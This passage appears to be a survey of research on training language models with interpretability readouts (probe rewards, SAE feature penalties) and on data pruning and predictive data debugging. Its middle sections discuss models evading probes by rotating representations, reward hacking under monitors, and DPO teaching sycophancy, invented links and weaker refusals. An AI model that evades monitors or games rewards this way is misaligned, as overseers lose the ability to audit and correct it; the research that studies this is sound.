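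The training rewarded good corrections and retractions but never rewarded maintaining a claim, so the model predictably almost stopped maintaining claims, even true ones. About 15 per cent of the claims flagged in these tests were true. The original model stood by 38 per cent of these true claims, but the trained model stood by almost none. It now wrongly disputes about one true claim per answer. In about 3 per cent of answers, a bad repair derailed everything that followed. In one, the model denied knowing the legal case it had been asked about, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just said.

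Other abilities changed little. The MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and scores on nine other benchmarks changed by a point or less. It is less clear how well the gains would hold elsewhere, because the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, and Gemini graded the results with the same instructions that had produced the probes' labels. The researchers checked more than 500 examples of Gemini's work by hand.

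### The price of a reward

The probes are much cheaper to run than Gemini, the grader they imitate. For the first 300 steps, with 32,768 repairs per step and a price of $35 per thousand web searches, Gemini would have cost $344,064. Computing the probe rewards cost about $3,818, or 90 times less. That excludes the cost of labeling the probes' training data, for which Gemini graded about 660,000 repairs. At one search each, those labels add roughly $23,000 and reduce the saving on a single run to about 13-fold. Gemini also checked 5 million claims, which this estimate doesn't include. A developer who reuses the probes in later runs would save more.

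The probes also worked better than Gemma's own ratings of its repairs. When the original model wrote a single repair, 17 per cent of the hallucinations caught were corrected or retracted. Using the probes to choose from 256 attempts raised this to 34 per cent, while asking Gemma to rate the attempts from 1 to 10 raised it only to 22 per cent. In an earlier version of the experiment, training against Gemma's ratings made the model hallucinate more. But the probes had been trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's grades, which Gemma didn't have when it rated the attempts. A better test of whether activations matter would be to train an ordinary text classifier on the same grades and use it as the reward, but Prasad and colleagues don't report doing this.

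### Features in the loss, the samples and the data

In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) from Alibaba's Qwen team released SAEs for seven Qwen models and tried other ways to train with readouts, using the SAEs' features to change the fine-tuning loss, the samples in reinforcement learning and the training data.

The loss experiment dealt with answers that slip into a language nobody asked for. This happens in fewer than 1 per cent of answers, and ordinary fine-tuning corrects it poorly because the examples only show the right language and never punish the wrong one. To find features for Chinese, Deng and colleagues subtracted each feature's average strength on other languages from its average on Chinese text. The Chinese feature grew stronger over the tokens leading up to a switch into Chinese. Removing its direction just before the switch made the switch less likely, while removing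 an unrelated language's direction had almost no effect. They then fine-tuned with this loss:

loss = prediction error + λ × average of Σ max(0, f − α)

Here f is the value of a Chinese feature on text in another language, before the SAE sets weak values to zero, and α is its usual average for that language. The penalty resembles Ustaomeroglu and Qu's from the previous section, without the squaring. The table gives the percentage of answers containing the unwanted language, with GRPO and a different penalty as the alternatives:

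| Model and unwanted language | Fine-tuning only | With GRPO | With other penalty | With feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Chinese | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Russian | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Korean | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, Russian | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, Korean | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

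The feature penalty did clearly better on the smaller model. On the larger one, it did only slightly better for Chinese, and with a smaller training set GRPO did slightly better for Russian (0.06 against 0.07). In the Chinese runs with that smaller set, scores on general benchmarks changed by −2.9 to +2.4 points.

The reinforcement learning experiment targeted answers that get stuck repeating themselves. If this happens once in 1,000 answers, a group of 16 samples includes one less than 2 per cent of the time, so training can seldom discourage it. To find the features involved, Deng and colleagues compared the activations for the first and last occurrence of the same repeated token. Adding a repetition feature's direction caused loops, and suppressing it reduced them. During training, they used the direction to steer one answer in every group into a loop, which earned a low reward.

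On Qwen models with 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters, repetition fell much faster and further than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Scores on a multilingual mathematics test rose by 2.3 to 5.8 points, while scores for following instructions fell by 0.7 to 2.1. The only baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper didn't test looping answers made without an SAE, which a script could supply by copying a paragraph repeatedly.

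They had first tried to steer towards good answers, much as VSPO does. This failed on tasks that need several exact steps of reasoning, and the steered text was sometimes too unnatural to be a good training example. Neither problem matters when the model is trained to avoid the steered answers.

For the data experiment, Deng and colleagues looked for safety-related features that a set of training examples never activated. They had a language model write requests based on each feature's description, kept the requests that did activate it, and added a refusal or a helpful answer as appropriate. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on general data plus 8,000 safety examples:

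| Safety examples | Harmful requests that succeed | Harmless requests refused | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 synthetic without features | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 from features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |

The features helped, and the result comes close to the 78.75 per cent achieved with 120,000 existing examples. But all of the improvement comes from the model refusing fewer harmless requests, and the number of harmful requests that succeeded rose slightly.

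### The objection to training on a readout

A probe's score is a proxy for the behaviour, so training may raise the score without improving the behaviour. Training against a probe that detects cheating could stop the cheating, or it could rotate the representation of cheating to a direction that the probe doesn't read. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning Systems Will Probably Look Like "Training on Interp"* (2026) argues that rotating the representation is easier. Cheating probably depends on circuits throughout the model, whereas gradient descent can quickly rotate the one direction that the probe reads. The same risk arises when a developer subtracts a concept's score from a reward based on human preferences.

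The objection predates these experiments. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 version: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". Their larger worry is losing an independent check. A developer who trains only on a model's answers can still examine its activations to find out whether it gives good answers for bad reasons, as Anthropic did in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. If training has also shaped the activations to look good, the model may pass that check when it shouldn't.

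Experiments have confirmed this danger. In Fel and colleagues' work on reward hacking, a probe became much worse at detecting hacking after training lowered the probe's score through the activations. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that plain probe penalties mostly failed to stop a model from cheating, although better-designed ones helped. Goodfire also concedes that naive versions of probe-based training fail in this way.

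### A frozen copy and a second set of tools

Goodfire's first reply is that the probe reads a frozen copy of the model. If the model in training rotates its representation of cheating, the copy still represents the same text along the old direction, so the rotation doesn't increase the reward. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses probe rewards to train a model that writes practice tasks, relies on the same argument.

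The model can still raise its reward by writing text that the probe overrates, such as a confident correction with the wrong year. That doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale over the 360 steps of the hallucination experiment. By Gemini's grading, the share of caught hallucinations that the model successfully corrected or retracted rose from 17 to 52 per cent, with one attempt each. This check would miss an error that Gemini makes consistently, because the probes learned from Gemini too. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might change the result. To guard against overfitting to a single probe, *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* also tests a group of probes and optimises for the worst case among them.

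The reward probes also kept working on the trained model's own activations. Using them to pick the best of 32 repairs gave a 55 per cent success rate, whether they read activations from the trained model or the frozen copy. This is encouraging but not very surprising, because the reward never depended on the trained model's activations, so training did not favour activations that would mislead the probes. Bottman and Oblomkov's frozen probe could likewise still rank puzzles after training that didn't use it.

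Byrnes offers a more general condition for when such a reward is safe. A person can feel bad because they believe a distant friend is suffering. In Byrnes's account, the brain's reward depends on that belief but doesn't directly rewrite it, because the brain stores and updates beliefs and desires separately. Language models have no such separation, and Byrnes thinks the straightforward version is almost certainly a very bad idea for them. A frozen copy provides some of this separation, since training can't alter it. But Byrnes later added a caveat that also applies to a frozen copy: if a deceptive plan happens to escape the detector, the reward will still reinforce it.

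Goodfire's second reply is to use different tools for training and testing. Training tools run at every step, so they need to use little compute, as SAEs do. A final test happens once, so it can use slower tools that need more compute, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate the model. Goodfire calls this proposal hypothetical and warns that tools built on the same assumptions may fail together. The evidence for it is indirect. Fel and colleagues' nonlinear probe still worked where linear ones had failed, so one kind of readout can still work after another fails. But the activation oracle in Szablewski and colleagues' study missed the quirk more often than not, so it is too weak for a final safety test.

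Nanda (2026) argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that researchers should settle these open questions by experiment. All training optimises an imperfect measure of good behaviour, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow this for answers but forbid it for activations. The model should be less likely to learn to evade the readout when it has another easy way to fit the data, because evasion then only has to be harder to learn than the alternative. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is yet reliable enough to serve as the final test that critics want to protect. One critic replied in the comments that AI companies will assume a useful method is harmless until someone proves otherwise, so research that makes it useful could do damage before that proof exists.

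Nanda worries most about refitting the probe during training. Each refit stops the model from using its latest way of evading the probe, and repeating this may eventually produce representations that no simple probe can read. Yet regular refitting made Fel and colleagues' penalty work in the bird experiment. The most effective version of the technique may therefore also be the most likely to interfere with later audits.

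### How much of this needs geometry?

For a probe to provide a reward, the activations have to contain the relevant information in a form that is easy to extract. Nobody needs to know what shape it has. A linear probe at least assumes a single direction, but the reward probes in *Features as Rewards* use attention. In simplified form, one head of such a probe computes

score = Σ wₜ (v · hₜ)

where hₜ is the activation of token t and v is a learned direction. The weights wₜ add up to 1 and themselves depend on the activations. If v · h is 0, 0 and 3 for the three tokens of a claim that ends in a year, equal weights give a score of 1, while a weight of 0.9 on the year gives 2.7. The correction probe has 32 heads, and training adjusts them all to match Gemini's grades. No one has to interpret the directions or check that they represent truth.

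Simpler probes can also provide training signals. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a reward probe on the final token's activation in a frozen model, using 3,766 labels that cost about $2.43. A commenter on Nanda's post points out that many ordinary reward models are also language models with a linear readout from the last layer. The results with probe rewards are therefore good evidence that activations contain useful information, but much weaker evidence that a developer has to understand how those activations are arranged.

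The Qwen experiments depend more on knowing what particular directions do. Removing the Chinese feature reduced language-switching before anyone trained a model with a penalty on it, which gave a reason to expect the penalty to work. For repetition, examining the features changed the method. Deng and colleagues had expected harmful loops and normal repetition to involve different features, but the features active in harmful loops were also active when a model repeated a question on request or copied out the options in a multiple-choice test. They decided against penalising these features because that might damage normal repetition, and generated looping answers instead. They didn't train a model with this penalty, so we don't know whether it would have done that damage.

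## Pruning data by position in representation space

Deng and colleagues used SAE features to find and fill gaps in a training set. Data pruning instead removes examples, to save compute or improve the result. Many pruning methods choose which examples to remove by using a trained model to turn each image or document into an embedding, a single vector that summarises it, and comparing the distances between embeddings. This is a less demanding use of the geometry than steering or ablation. The developer doesn't have to find a concept's direction, and the embeddings can't go out of date during training because they are computed once, before the run starts.

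### Typical and atypical examples

The basic algorithm embeds every example and groups the embeddings with k-means. This standard method places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Each example's score is its distance to the nearest centre. The developer then keeps a fixed fraction of the examples, either those closest to their centres (typical) or those furthest away (atypical).

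Take six images whose embeddings have two numbers each. With k = 2, the centres end up at (0, 0) for the cats and (20, 0) for the dogs:

| Image | Embedding | Distance to centre | Half that keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | (2, 0) | 2 | typical |
| Cat B | (4, 0) | 4 | typical |
| Cat C | (−6, 0) | 6 | atypical |
| Dog D | (20, 3) | 3 | typical |
| Dog E | (20, 5) | 5 | atypical |
| Dog F | (20, −8) | 8 | atypical |

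The typical half has two cats and one dog, and the atypical half has one cat and two dogs, because the dogs are more spread out. So pruning by this score changes the balance between classes, even though the score doesn't use the labels.

### The theory behind keeping hard examples

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues introduced this method in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022). A model's error usually falls as a power of the amount of training data, and the exponent is often small. For one large language model it was 0.095, so ten times as much data lowered the loss by only about 20 per cent. Sorscher and colleagues asked whether choosing the examples well could reduce error faster.

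They studied a perceptron, a classifier that adds up its inputs with weights and outputs the sign of the sum. A "teacher" perceptron with weights T labels random inputs x, so that y = sign(T · x), and a "student" learns from the labelled examples. To decide which examples to keep, they briefly train a probe student with weights J and compute each example's margin:

m = y (J · x)

An example's margin is its distance from the probe's decision boundary, and examples with smaller margins are harder to classify.

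According to the theory, a developer with little data should keep the easy examples, and one with plenty should keep the hard ones. Suppose the teacher's weights are T = (1, 0) and a student starting from zero learns from a single example, which sets its weights to yx. The easy example (3, 1) gives the student weights of (3, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the teacher's. The hard example (0.1, 2) gives it weights of (0.1, 2), with a similarity of only 0.05. Once a student's weights point in roughly the right direction, it classifies nearly all easy examples correctly and learns little from more of them. Its remaining mistakes lie near the boundary, where the hard examples are.

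With random examples, the student's error falls in proportion to 1/α, where α is the number of examples per weight. If the developer keeps only the hardest examples, and these make up a fixed fraction of the dataset, the error falls faster at first but then returns to the 1/α rate. If the developer keeps a smaller fraction as the dataset grows, the error falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept.

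This result requires a very good probe. In the ideal case, the probe points in exactly the teacher's direction, so the developer would already know what the student is being trained to learn. If the probe is off by 10 degrees, keeping less than 24 per cent of a very large dataset brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46 per cent.

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on image classifiers. As their analysis of perceptrons predicted, the switch from easy to hard examples appeared in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Error also fell faster than a power law on CIFAR-10, the much larger ImageNet and a set of house numbers, over the dataset sizes they tried. But these experiments ranked images by trained networks' errors on them or by how much the networks had to memorise them, which requires labels and, for ImageNet, a lot of compute.

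They replaced those scores with the distance to the nearest cluster centre. On ImageNet, this distance matched the best of those scores until only 70 to 80 per cent of the images were left. A developer could discard about 20 per cent of ImageNet without losing accuracy, which is useful but far from an exponential improvement. All the scores they tested also made class imbalance worse, as in the six-image example, so the researchers partly rebalanced the classes in every ImageNet experiment.

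### When a score loses to random choice

Random pruning is hard to beat when a developer keeps 30 per cent of the data or less. In *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, Ayed and Hayou (2023) explain that this is because a method that scores each example separately and keeps everything on one side of a cut-off always discards the same region of the data. The trained model gets no information about that region, however large the dataset. For example, keeping the atypical half of the six images discards everything near the centres, and adding a million more images of the same kind would not change that.

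Pruning data by score has proven limits. For any score, including one that ignores labels, there is some distribution of data on which it does worse than random pruning once the fraction kept is small enough. This doesn't establish whether a developer's own dataset is one of the bad cases. A stronger result applies to two-class problems with noisy labels. If the score depends on the label and the model is flexible enough, pruning a large enough share of the data gives a worse model than random pruning, even with unlimited data.

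This is compatible with the perceptron theory because the teacher in that theory labels every example correctly, which makes every hard example informative. In Ayed and Hayou's simulation, labels are partly random, and the hardest examples are those with the less likely label. Keeping only the hardest 20 per cent therefore swapped the labels in opposite corners of the data. Pruning by distance to a cluster centre avoids this particular failure because it doesn't use labels.

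Their remedy is to choose some of the kept examples at random from those the score would discard, and to give these more weight. Suppose a developer keeps 200,000 of a million examples, 180,000 by score and 20,000 at random from the other 820,000. Each random example then stands for 41 of those 820,000 and counts 41 times in the loss. With enough data, this makes the method as good as random pruning, but not necessarily better.

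### Duplicates and coverage

Removing near-duplicates is a more modest goal, and it has worked better. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) clusters the embeddings and compares every pair within each cluster. It treats a pair as duplicates if their cosine similarity is above a threshold, and keeps only the member of each duplicate group that is furthest from the cluster's centre. In the six-image example, A and B are close together, and so are D and E, so the method would keep B, C, E and F. For a collection of 440 million images, using 50,000 clusters reduces the number of comparisons from about 190 quadrillion to under 5 trillion.

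That collection, part of a web dataset called LAION, contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag and 318,000 of an "Image not found" icon. Abbas and colleagues removed half of the images and trained CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, in half as many steps. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.7 to 68.3 per cent. Finding the duplicates took about 1 per cent of the compute needed for training. On C4, a text dataset that others had already partly cleaned, the saving was only 10 to 15 per cent.

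The position of the duplicate that was kept made little difference to accuracy. When LAION was cut to 40 per cent of its size, accuracy was 66.7 per cent with the duplicate nearest the centre, 66.9 per cent with the one furthest away and 66.9 per cent with a random one. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from not training on the same picture thousands of times.

Developers now use this method. NVIDIA's *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) removed about 30 per cent of its training video this way. *CuraWeb* (2026), a pipeline for web text, found clusters in which up to 99.96 per cent of documents were duplicates. It replaces the fixed threshold with weighted voting to avoid deleting useful technical documents that merely resemble one another.

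Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *D4*, combined deduplication with the distance score for language models. They removed duplicates first, because large groups of them attract cluster centres, then clustered the remaining documents again and dropped the most typical. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the result took 20 per cent fewer steps to match one trained on random documents. This saved about 4,300 GPU hours, but computing the embeddings used 888 of them.

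Coreset methods aim for coverage instead. A coreset is a small subset on which training gives nearly the same result as training on everything. Greedy k-centre selection, a common way to build one, starts from any example and repeatedly adds the one furthest from all those chosen so far. Starting from cat A, it would add dog F and then dog E. Every image is then within 8 units of a chosen one, compared with 10 for the atypical half and 11 for the typical half. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) describes this kind of selection as especially effective for instruction data. The selection needs only one pass of the model over each example. Abbas, Rusak and colleagues, in *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters*, use an intermediate approach, giving each cluster a quota that depends on how spread out it is and how far it is from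 the others.

### Pretraining text in 2026

Recent comparisons on pretraining text are a harder test for embedding methods because they include quality classifiers. These small models score documents by how much they resemble good text, such as educational pages or clear answers to questions.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Spokes*, trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, chosen from two web collections. Their own method doesn't use embeddings. It represents each document by the gradient it produces in a small model, and looks for a set of documents whose gradients point in many different directions. It measures this with the Vendi score

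exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where the λ's are the shares of the set that lie along each of its main directions. Four identical documents score 1, two pairs of duplicates with perpendicular gradients score 2, and four documents with perpendicular gradients score 4. The table gives average accuracy on ten benchmarks:

| Selection method | DCLM (heavily filtered) | FineWeb (lightly filtered) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5 | 45.1 |
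| SemDeDup | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| Gradient diversity | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| Quality classifier | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Gradient diversity and quality | 54.0 | 46.5 |

Semantic deduplication did no better than random choice on DCLM and worse on FineWeb. The comparison may be unfair, because Lee and colleagues adjusted the method's threshold until it removed half the documents. On FineWeb, this meant treating documents with a similarity of only 0.75 as duplicates, so the method probably deleted many that merely shared a topic. Gradient diversity beat random choice by about half a point, which is small for single scores without error bars. Combining gradient diversity with quality gave a larger gain on both collections. Every method used the same training compute, but computing gradients takes additional compute that random choice doesn't need.

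Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, did use embeddings. They add documents whose embeddings point in directions that are still rare among those already chosen. A candidate's score is

Σ zᵢ² / (σᵢ² + λ)

where zᵢ is the candidate's component along the i-th main direction of the chosen documents, σᵢ² is the share of those documents along that direction, and λ is a very small constant. If 90 per cent of the chosen data lies along one direction and 10 per cent along another, a candidate of length 1 scores about 1.1 along the common direction and 10 along the rare one.

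They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens, first on web text alone and then on a mixture with 30 per cent program code. General ability is average accuracy on seven benchmarks. Code error is in bits per byte, so lower is better:

| How they chose the web text | General, web only | Code error, web only | General, with code | Code error, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 47.7 | 2.73 | 49.3 | 0.645 |
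| Leverage score, top 40% | 48.9 | 2.56 | 49.9 | 0.625 |
| Quality classifier, top 40% | 50.2 | 2.67 | 51.5 | 0.637 |

The quality classifier was best on general ability and the geometric method was best on code. The classifier still beat random choice on code in both mixtures, although Ma and colleagues present the code result as a failure of quality filtering, which they say discards too much code. Adding code to the training data cut the error by about three quarters, while the choice of web text changed it by 6 per cent at most.

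The largest reported saving comes from a method that uses no embeddings. In *Predictive Data Selection*, Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025) start from the finding that models' losses on some texts predict their benchmark scores. A page is predictive if better models consistently have a lower loss on it, and Shum and colleagues assume that predictive pages are also good to learn from. They trained a simple text classifier to recognise such pages. Models trained on 30 billion tokens chosen by the classifier outperformed models trained on 300 billion unselected tokens. The method also beat two widely used quality filters in a test with 3-billion-parameter models. The tenfold saving is much larger than D4's 20 per cent, although the two studies used different models, data and baselines.

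### Instruction data at full scale

Developers use instruction data, which pairs requests with good replies, to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Researchers had tested most methods for selecting this data by choosing about 10,000 examples from pools of at most 200,000. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, repeated the test with a pool of 5.8 million.

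Their best method, RDS+, uses the activations of the model they plan to train. It averages the last layer's activations over each training example's tokens, weighted by position, and does the same for a small set of examples from the target task. It then cycles through the target examples, each time adding the unused training example with the highest cosine similarity to the current one. Unlike distance to a cluster centre, this score depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

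The table gives Llama 2 7B's average scores on seven tests, including mathematics, programming and chat. For the first two columns of results, Ivison and colleagues chose 10,000 examples separately for each test. For the last column, they chose 326,000 examples for all seven tests together.

| Selection method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
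| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middling loss | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD (loss on the reply with and without the request) | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS (similar gradients) | 44.2 | – | – |
| Similar embeddings, NV-Embed-v2 | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Similar embeddings, GTR-base | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

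All three loss-based methods did worse than random selection, and their scores fell when the pool grew. A larger pool contains more extreme examples, many of which may be bad data. This doesn't contradict Shum and colleagues' result, because they looked for text on which models' losses track their ability, not text with a high loss. LESS was second best on the small pool but needed too much compute to run on the large one.

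RDS+ matched the score from training on the whole pool (50.8) with about 6 per cent of the examples. It also beat the mixture human experts had assembled from the same sources (49.5). Its lead of more than 3 points over balanced random choice is probably real, although the random scores are averages of three runs and the others come from single runs. RDS+ also led on a second pool with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, scoring 76.1 against 74.7 for balanced random choice.

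RDS+ compares less favourably at equal compute, because it has to run a 7-billion-parameter model over every example in the pool. It outperforms random selection only once the selected set reaches roughly 326,000 examples. For smaller sets, a developer does better to spend that compute on training with more random examples. Smaller selection models also worked well, and using one would lower that threshold.

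### The choice of embedding model

Ivison and colleagues used NV-Embed-v2, GTR-base and RDS+ to choose examples by the same rule, cosine similarity to the target examples. With the large pool, the three methods scored 41.6, 46.4 and 50.5. NV-Embed-v2 scored lowest even though it topped a public leaderboard for embedding models at the time, so a good general reputation was a poor guide. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended chat, the scores were 10.9, 43.8 and 53.5. This test accounts for nearly all of the gap between NV-Embed-v2 and GTR-base, and about two thirds of the gap between NV-Embed-v2 and RDS+.

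*Which Data Matter?* (2026) found a similar dependence in speech recognition when selecting 5 per cent of a large dataset. Choosing recordings by their SBERT text embeddings gave the largest improvement on one test set but made the model worse on another.

In other experiments, the choice of embedding model hardly mattered. Abbas and colleagues deduplicated LAION with two CLIP models trained on different data, and the resulting accuracies were 66.90 and 66.96 per cent. *Rethinking Data Selection as Distribution Matching on Semantic Manifolds* (2026) tested embedding models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters for selecting instruction data. All three clearly beat random selection, and the smallest was often nearly as good as the largest. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) built quality classifiers on two different embedding models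 and found only modest differences between the models trained on the selected text.

These results are consistent with each other if the choice of embedding model matters most when the task requires judging relevance. Any competent model will place two copies of a flag close together. Whether a grammar exercise counts as similar to a chat request depends on which properties the model encodes most strongly, and these vary between models. They may vary little between three models of different sizes from one family, trained in the same way.

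The geometric rule seems to matter less than the embedding model. When Ma and colleagues kept half the documents, three ways of spreading the selection across embedding space gave average scores between 47.5 and 48.2, compared with 47.7 for random choice. In Ivison and colleagues' study, scores varied by about 9 points across embedding models. The two studies used different tests and kinds of data, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, and nobody seems to have varied both the rule and the embedding model in one large experiment.

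### Saving compute without choosing what the model learns

Removing half the data without changing the resulting model gives a developer control only over the cost of training. Usually the model does change, but in ways that the geometry didn't predict. With 63 per cent of LAION left after deduplication, CLIP's accuracy rose by 15.3 points on handwritten digits. It fell by 6.4 points on one set of aerial and satellite images and rose by 3.7 on another. The average change was favourable, which is enough for a developer concerned with cost. Average accuracy can also fail to reflect social effects, and *FairDeDup* modifies SemDeDup because of concerns about how deduplication affects the biases that models learn from web images.

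After seeing that D4 made models worse at predicting ordinary web pages, Tirumala and colleagues could at least explain why. Those pages have embeddings close to the cluster centres, where D4 removes the most documents. In principle, a developer could have predicted this from the embeddings before training. But a developer couldn't use the same check to predict whether the model will become more honest or more sycophantic, because distance from a centre measures how unusual a document is, not what a model would learn from it. For that, a developer has to filter by a named concept, which the next section covers.

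RDS+ comes closer to controlling behaviour. After training on 10,000 examples chosen for their similarity to school mathematics problems, Llama 2 scored 33.9 on a mathematics test, compared with 16.5 after training on a balanced random selection. The developer specified the skill through examples, and RDS+ used similarity in activation space to find data that taught it. A person could have done some of this without activations by picking datasets by name, since RDS+ favoured sources of step-by-step reasoning for mathematics and a coding dataset for programming.

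The target examples also have to cover everything the developer wants to keep. Ivison and colleagues chose data by its similarity to Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat requests, without using any examples from their seven tests. On the first pool, this worked almost as well as RDS+ with examples from the tests (50.4 against 50.9). On the second pool, compared with balanced random choice, it raised the model's chat score from 72.4 to 84.5 but lowered its reading comprehension score from 87.4 to 66.3 and its average from 74.7 to 67.3.

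## Predicting what a dataset will teach before training

Developers have a better chance of predicting what a model will learn from preference data than from ordinary text. DPO trains a model to favor the chosen responses over the rejected ones, so the model can pick up anything that separates the two groups, including habits nobody meant to reward. If the chosen responses contain more emoji, the model will probably use more emoji.

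*Anatomy of Post-Training*, a June 2026 paper from Goodfire, uses SAE features to list such differences before DPO starts. Unlike pruning by distance to a cluster centre, the method is meant to identify what the model would learn from the data. Goodfire calls this predictive data debugging and is building it into a product.

### From feature counts to a ranked list

The researchers started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned from example replies but not yet from preferences. They trained an SAE with about 65,000 features, ran it over both responses in every pair, and recorded how often each feature was active. Single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the researchers combined features that tend to be active in the same texts into 814 groups.

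They also sorted the preference pairs into 512 topics, typically of about 400 pairs each, using the features active in the two responses combined. They ignored the labels "chosen" and "rejected" at this stage. Sorting the pairs by how the two responses differ would have produced a difference in every topic by construction.

Next, they scored each feature group on each pair. A feature counts as +1 if it is active only in the chosen response, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. (Active means firing on more than 1 per cent of the response's tokens.) The average over the group is u, and the score for a topic and a feature group is

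Δ = average u inside the topic − average u in all other pairs

Take a group of two refusal features and four preference pairs:

| Pair | Topic | Feature 1 active in | Feature 2 active in | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Crime fiction | rejected only | rejected only | −1 |
| B | Crime fiction | rejected only | both | −0.5 |
| C | Cooking | chosen only | neither | 0.5 |
| D | Cooking | both | neither | 0 |

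The average is −0.75 for crime fiction and 0.25 for the other pairs, so Δ is −1. The labels favour less refusal on crime fiction than elsewhere, so a developer should expect DPO to weaken refusal in that genre. Subtracting the average for the other pairs matters because chosen responses may be longer, which would make almost every feature look favoured.

With more than 400,000 combinations of topic and feature group, some will score highly by chance. The researchers therefore split the data in half and kept a combination only if Δ had the same sign in both halves. A combination with no real effect would pass this check half the time, so much of the filtering comes from ranking combinations by the smaller of their scores on the two halves.

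Another version of the method groups the features of the prompts and measures how the chosen responses differ for each kind of prompt. This can separate refusing a dangerous request from refusing to give harmless advice, which a dataset-wide average would mix together. Many of these groups cover only about 0.1 per cent of the data, or some 260 pairs.

### How well the predictions held up

The researchers tested the method on Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the OLMo 3 models. They trained the Llama model on it with DPO and collected the model's answers to Dolci prompts before and after training. They then ran the SAE over the answers to measure how much each feature group had changed. The differences between chosen and rejected responses predicted these changes with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would mean the predictions explained all the variation. For predictions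 tied to particular kinds of prompt, R² was 0.58.

The figure of 0.9 is weaker evidence about behaviour than it seems, because the predictions and the outcomes are both measurements of the same SAE features, on prompts from the same dataset. DPO rewards the model for writing more like the chosen responses, so features that are more common in those responses should become more common in its answers. The result confirms that this happens and that SAE features can track it, but doesn't show that the features' labels are right or that the model changes in the same way on unfamiliar prompts. Many of the dataset-wide differences concern formatting and stock phrases, so it would help to know how well a simple word count predicts the same changes.

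Tests that don't rely on SAE features are more convincing. The method flagged pairs in which the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. On standard safety benchmarks, the model did refuse fewer harmful requests after DPO. The prompt-specific version flagged four narrower habits, and all four grew:

- flattering users who ask pseudo-profound questions about physics
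- adding links to answers on sensitive topics
- recognising which benchmark a question comes from
- writing fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's summary of the work, adds that almost all the links were invented. It also reports that the researchers had expected DPO to make the model more sycophantic in general, but their usual tests showed almost no change. In the physics case, sycophancy increased only on the kind of prompt they had identified from the data, so an ordinary evaluation would probably have missed it. These four habits were among the most striking items on a long list, so they don't show how often a flagged behaviour appears in the trained model.

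In its own account, Ai2 (2026), the research institute that developed OLMo, credits its release of the preference data, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and evaluations with letting Goodfire change one component at a time and compare the result with official checkpoints. Someone with only a finished model couldn't do this. Ai2 is more cautious about the safety result, reporting that Goodfire traced "part of" the decline to individual examples. It describes the fan fiction as a change in OLMo, although the paper's experiment used Llama trained on OLMo's data.

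### Four corrections from one formula

After finding an unwanted concept, a developer has to stop the model from learning it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* derives several ways of doing so from one formula. In theory, training on a reward with a penalty for drifting from the original model leads to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where r is the reward for a response and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward is really a sum of logarithms of concept scores c, such as one for helpfulness and one for bold text. The formula then becomes a product:

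new probability ∝ old probability × (c₁ × c₂ × …)^(1/β)

Take β = 1 and two responses that the original model is equally likely to give:

| Response | Helpfulness | Bold text | Product | New probability | Without the bold score |
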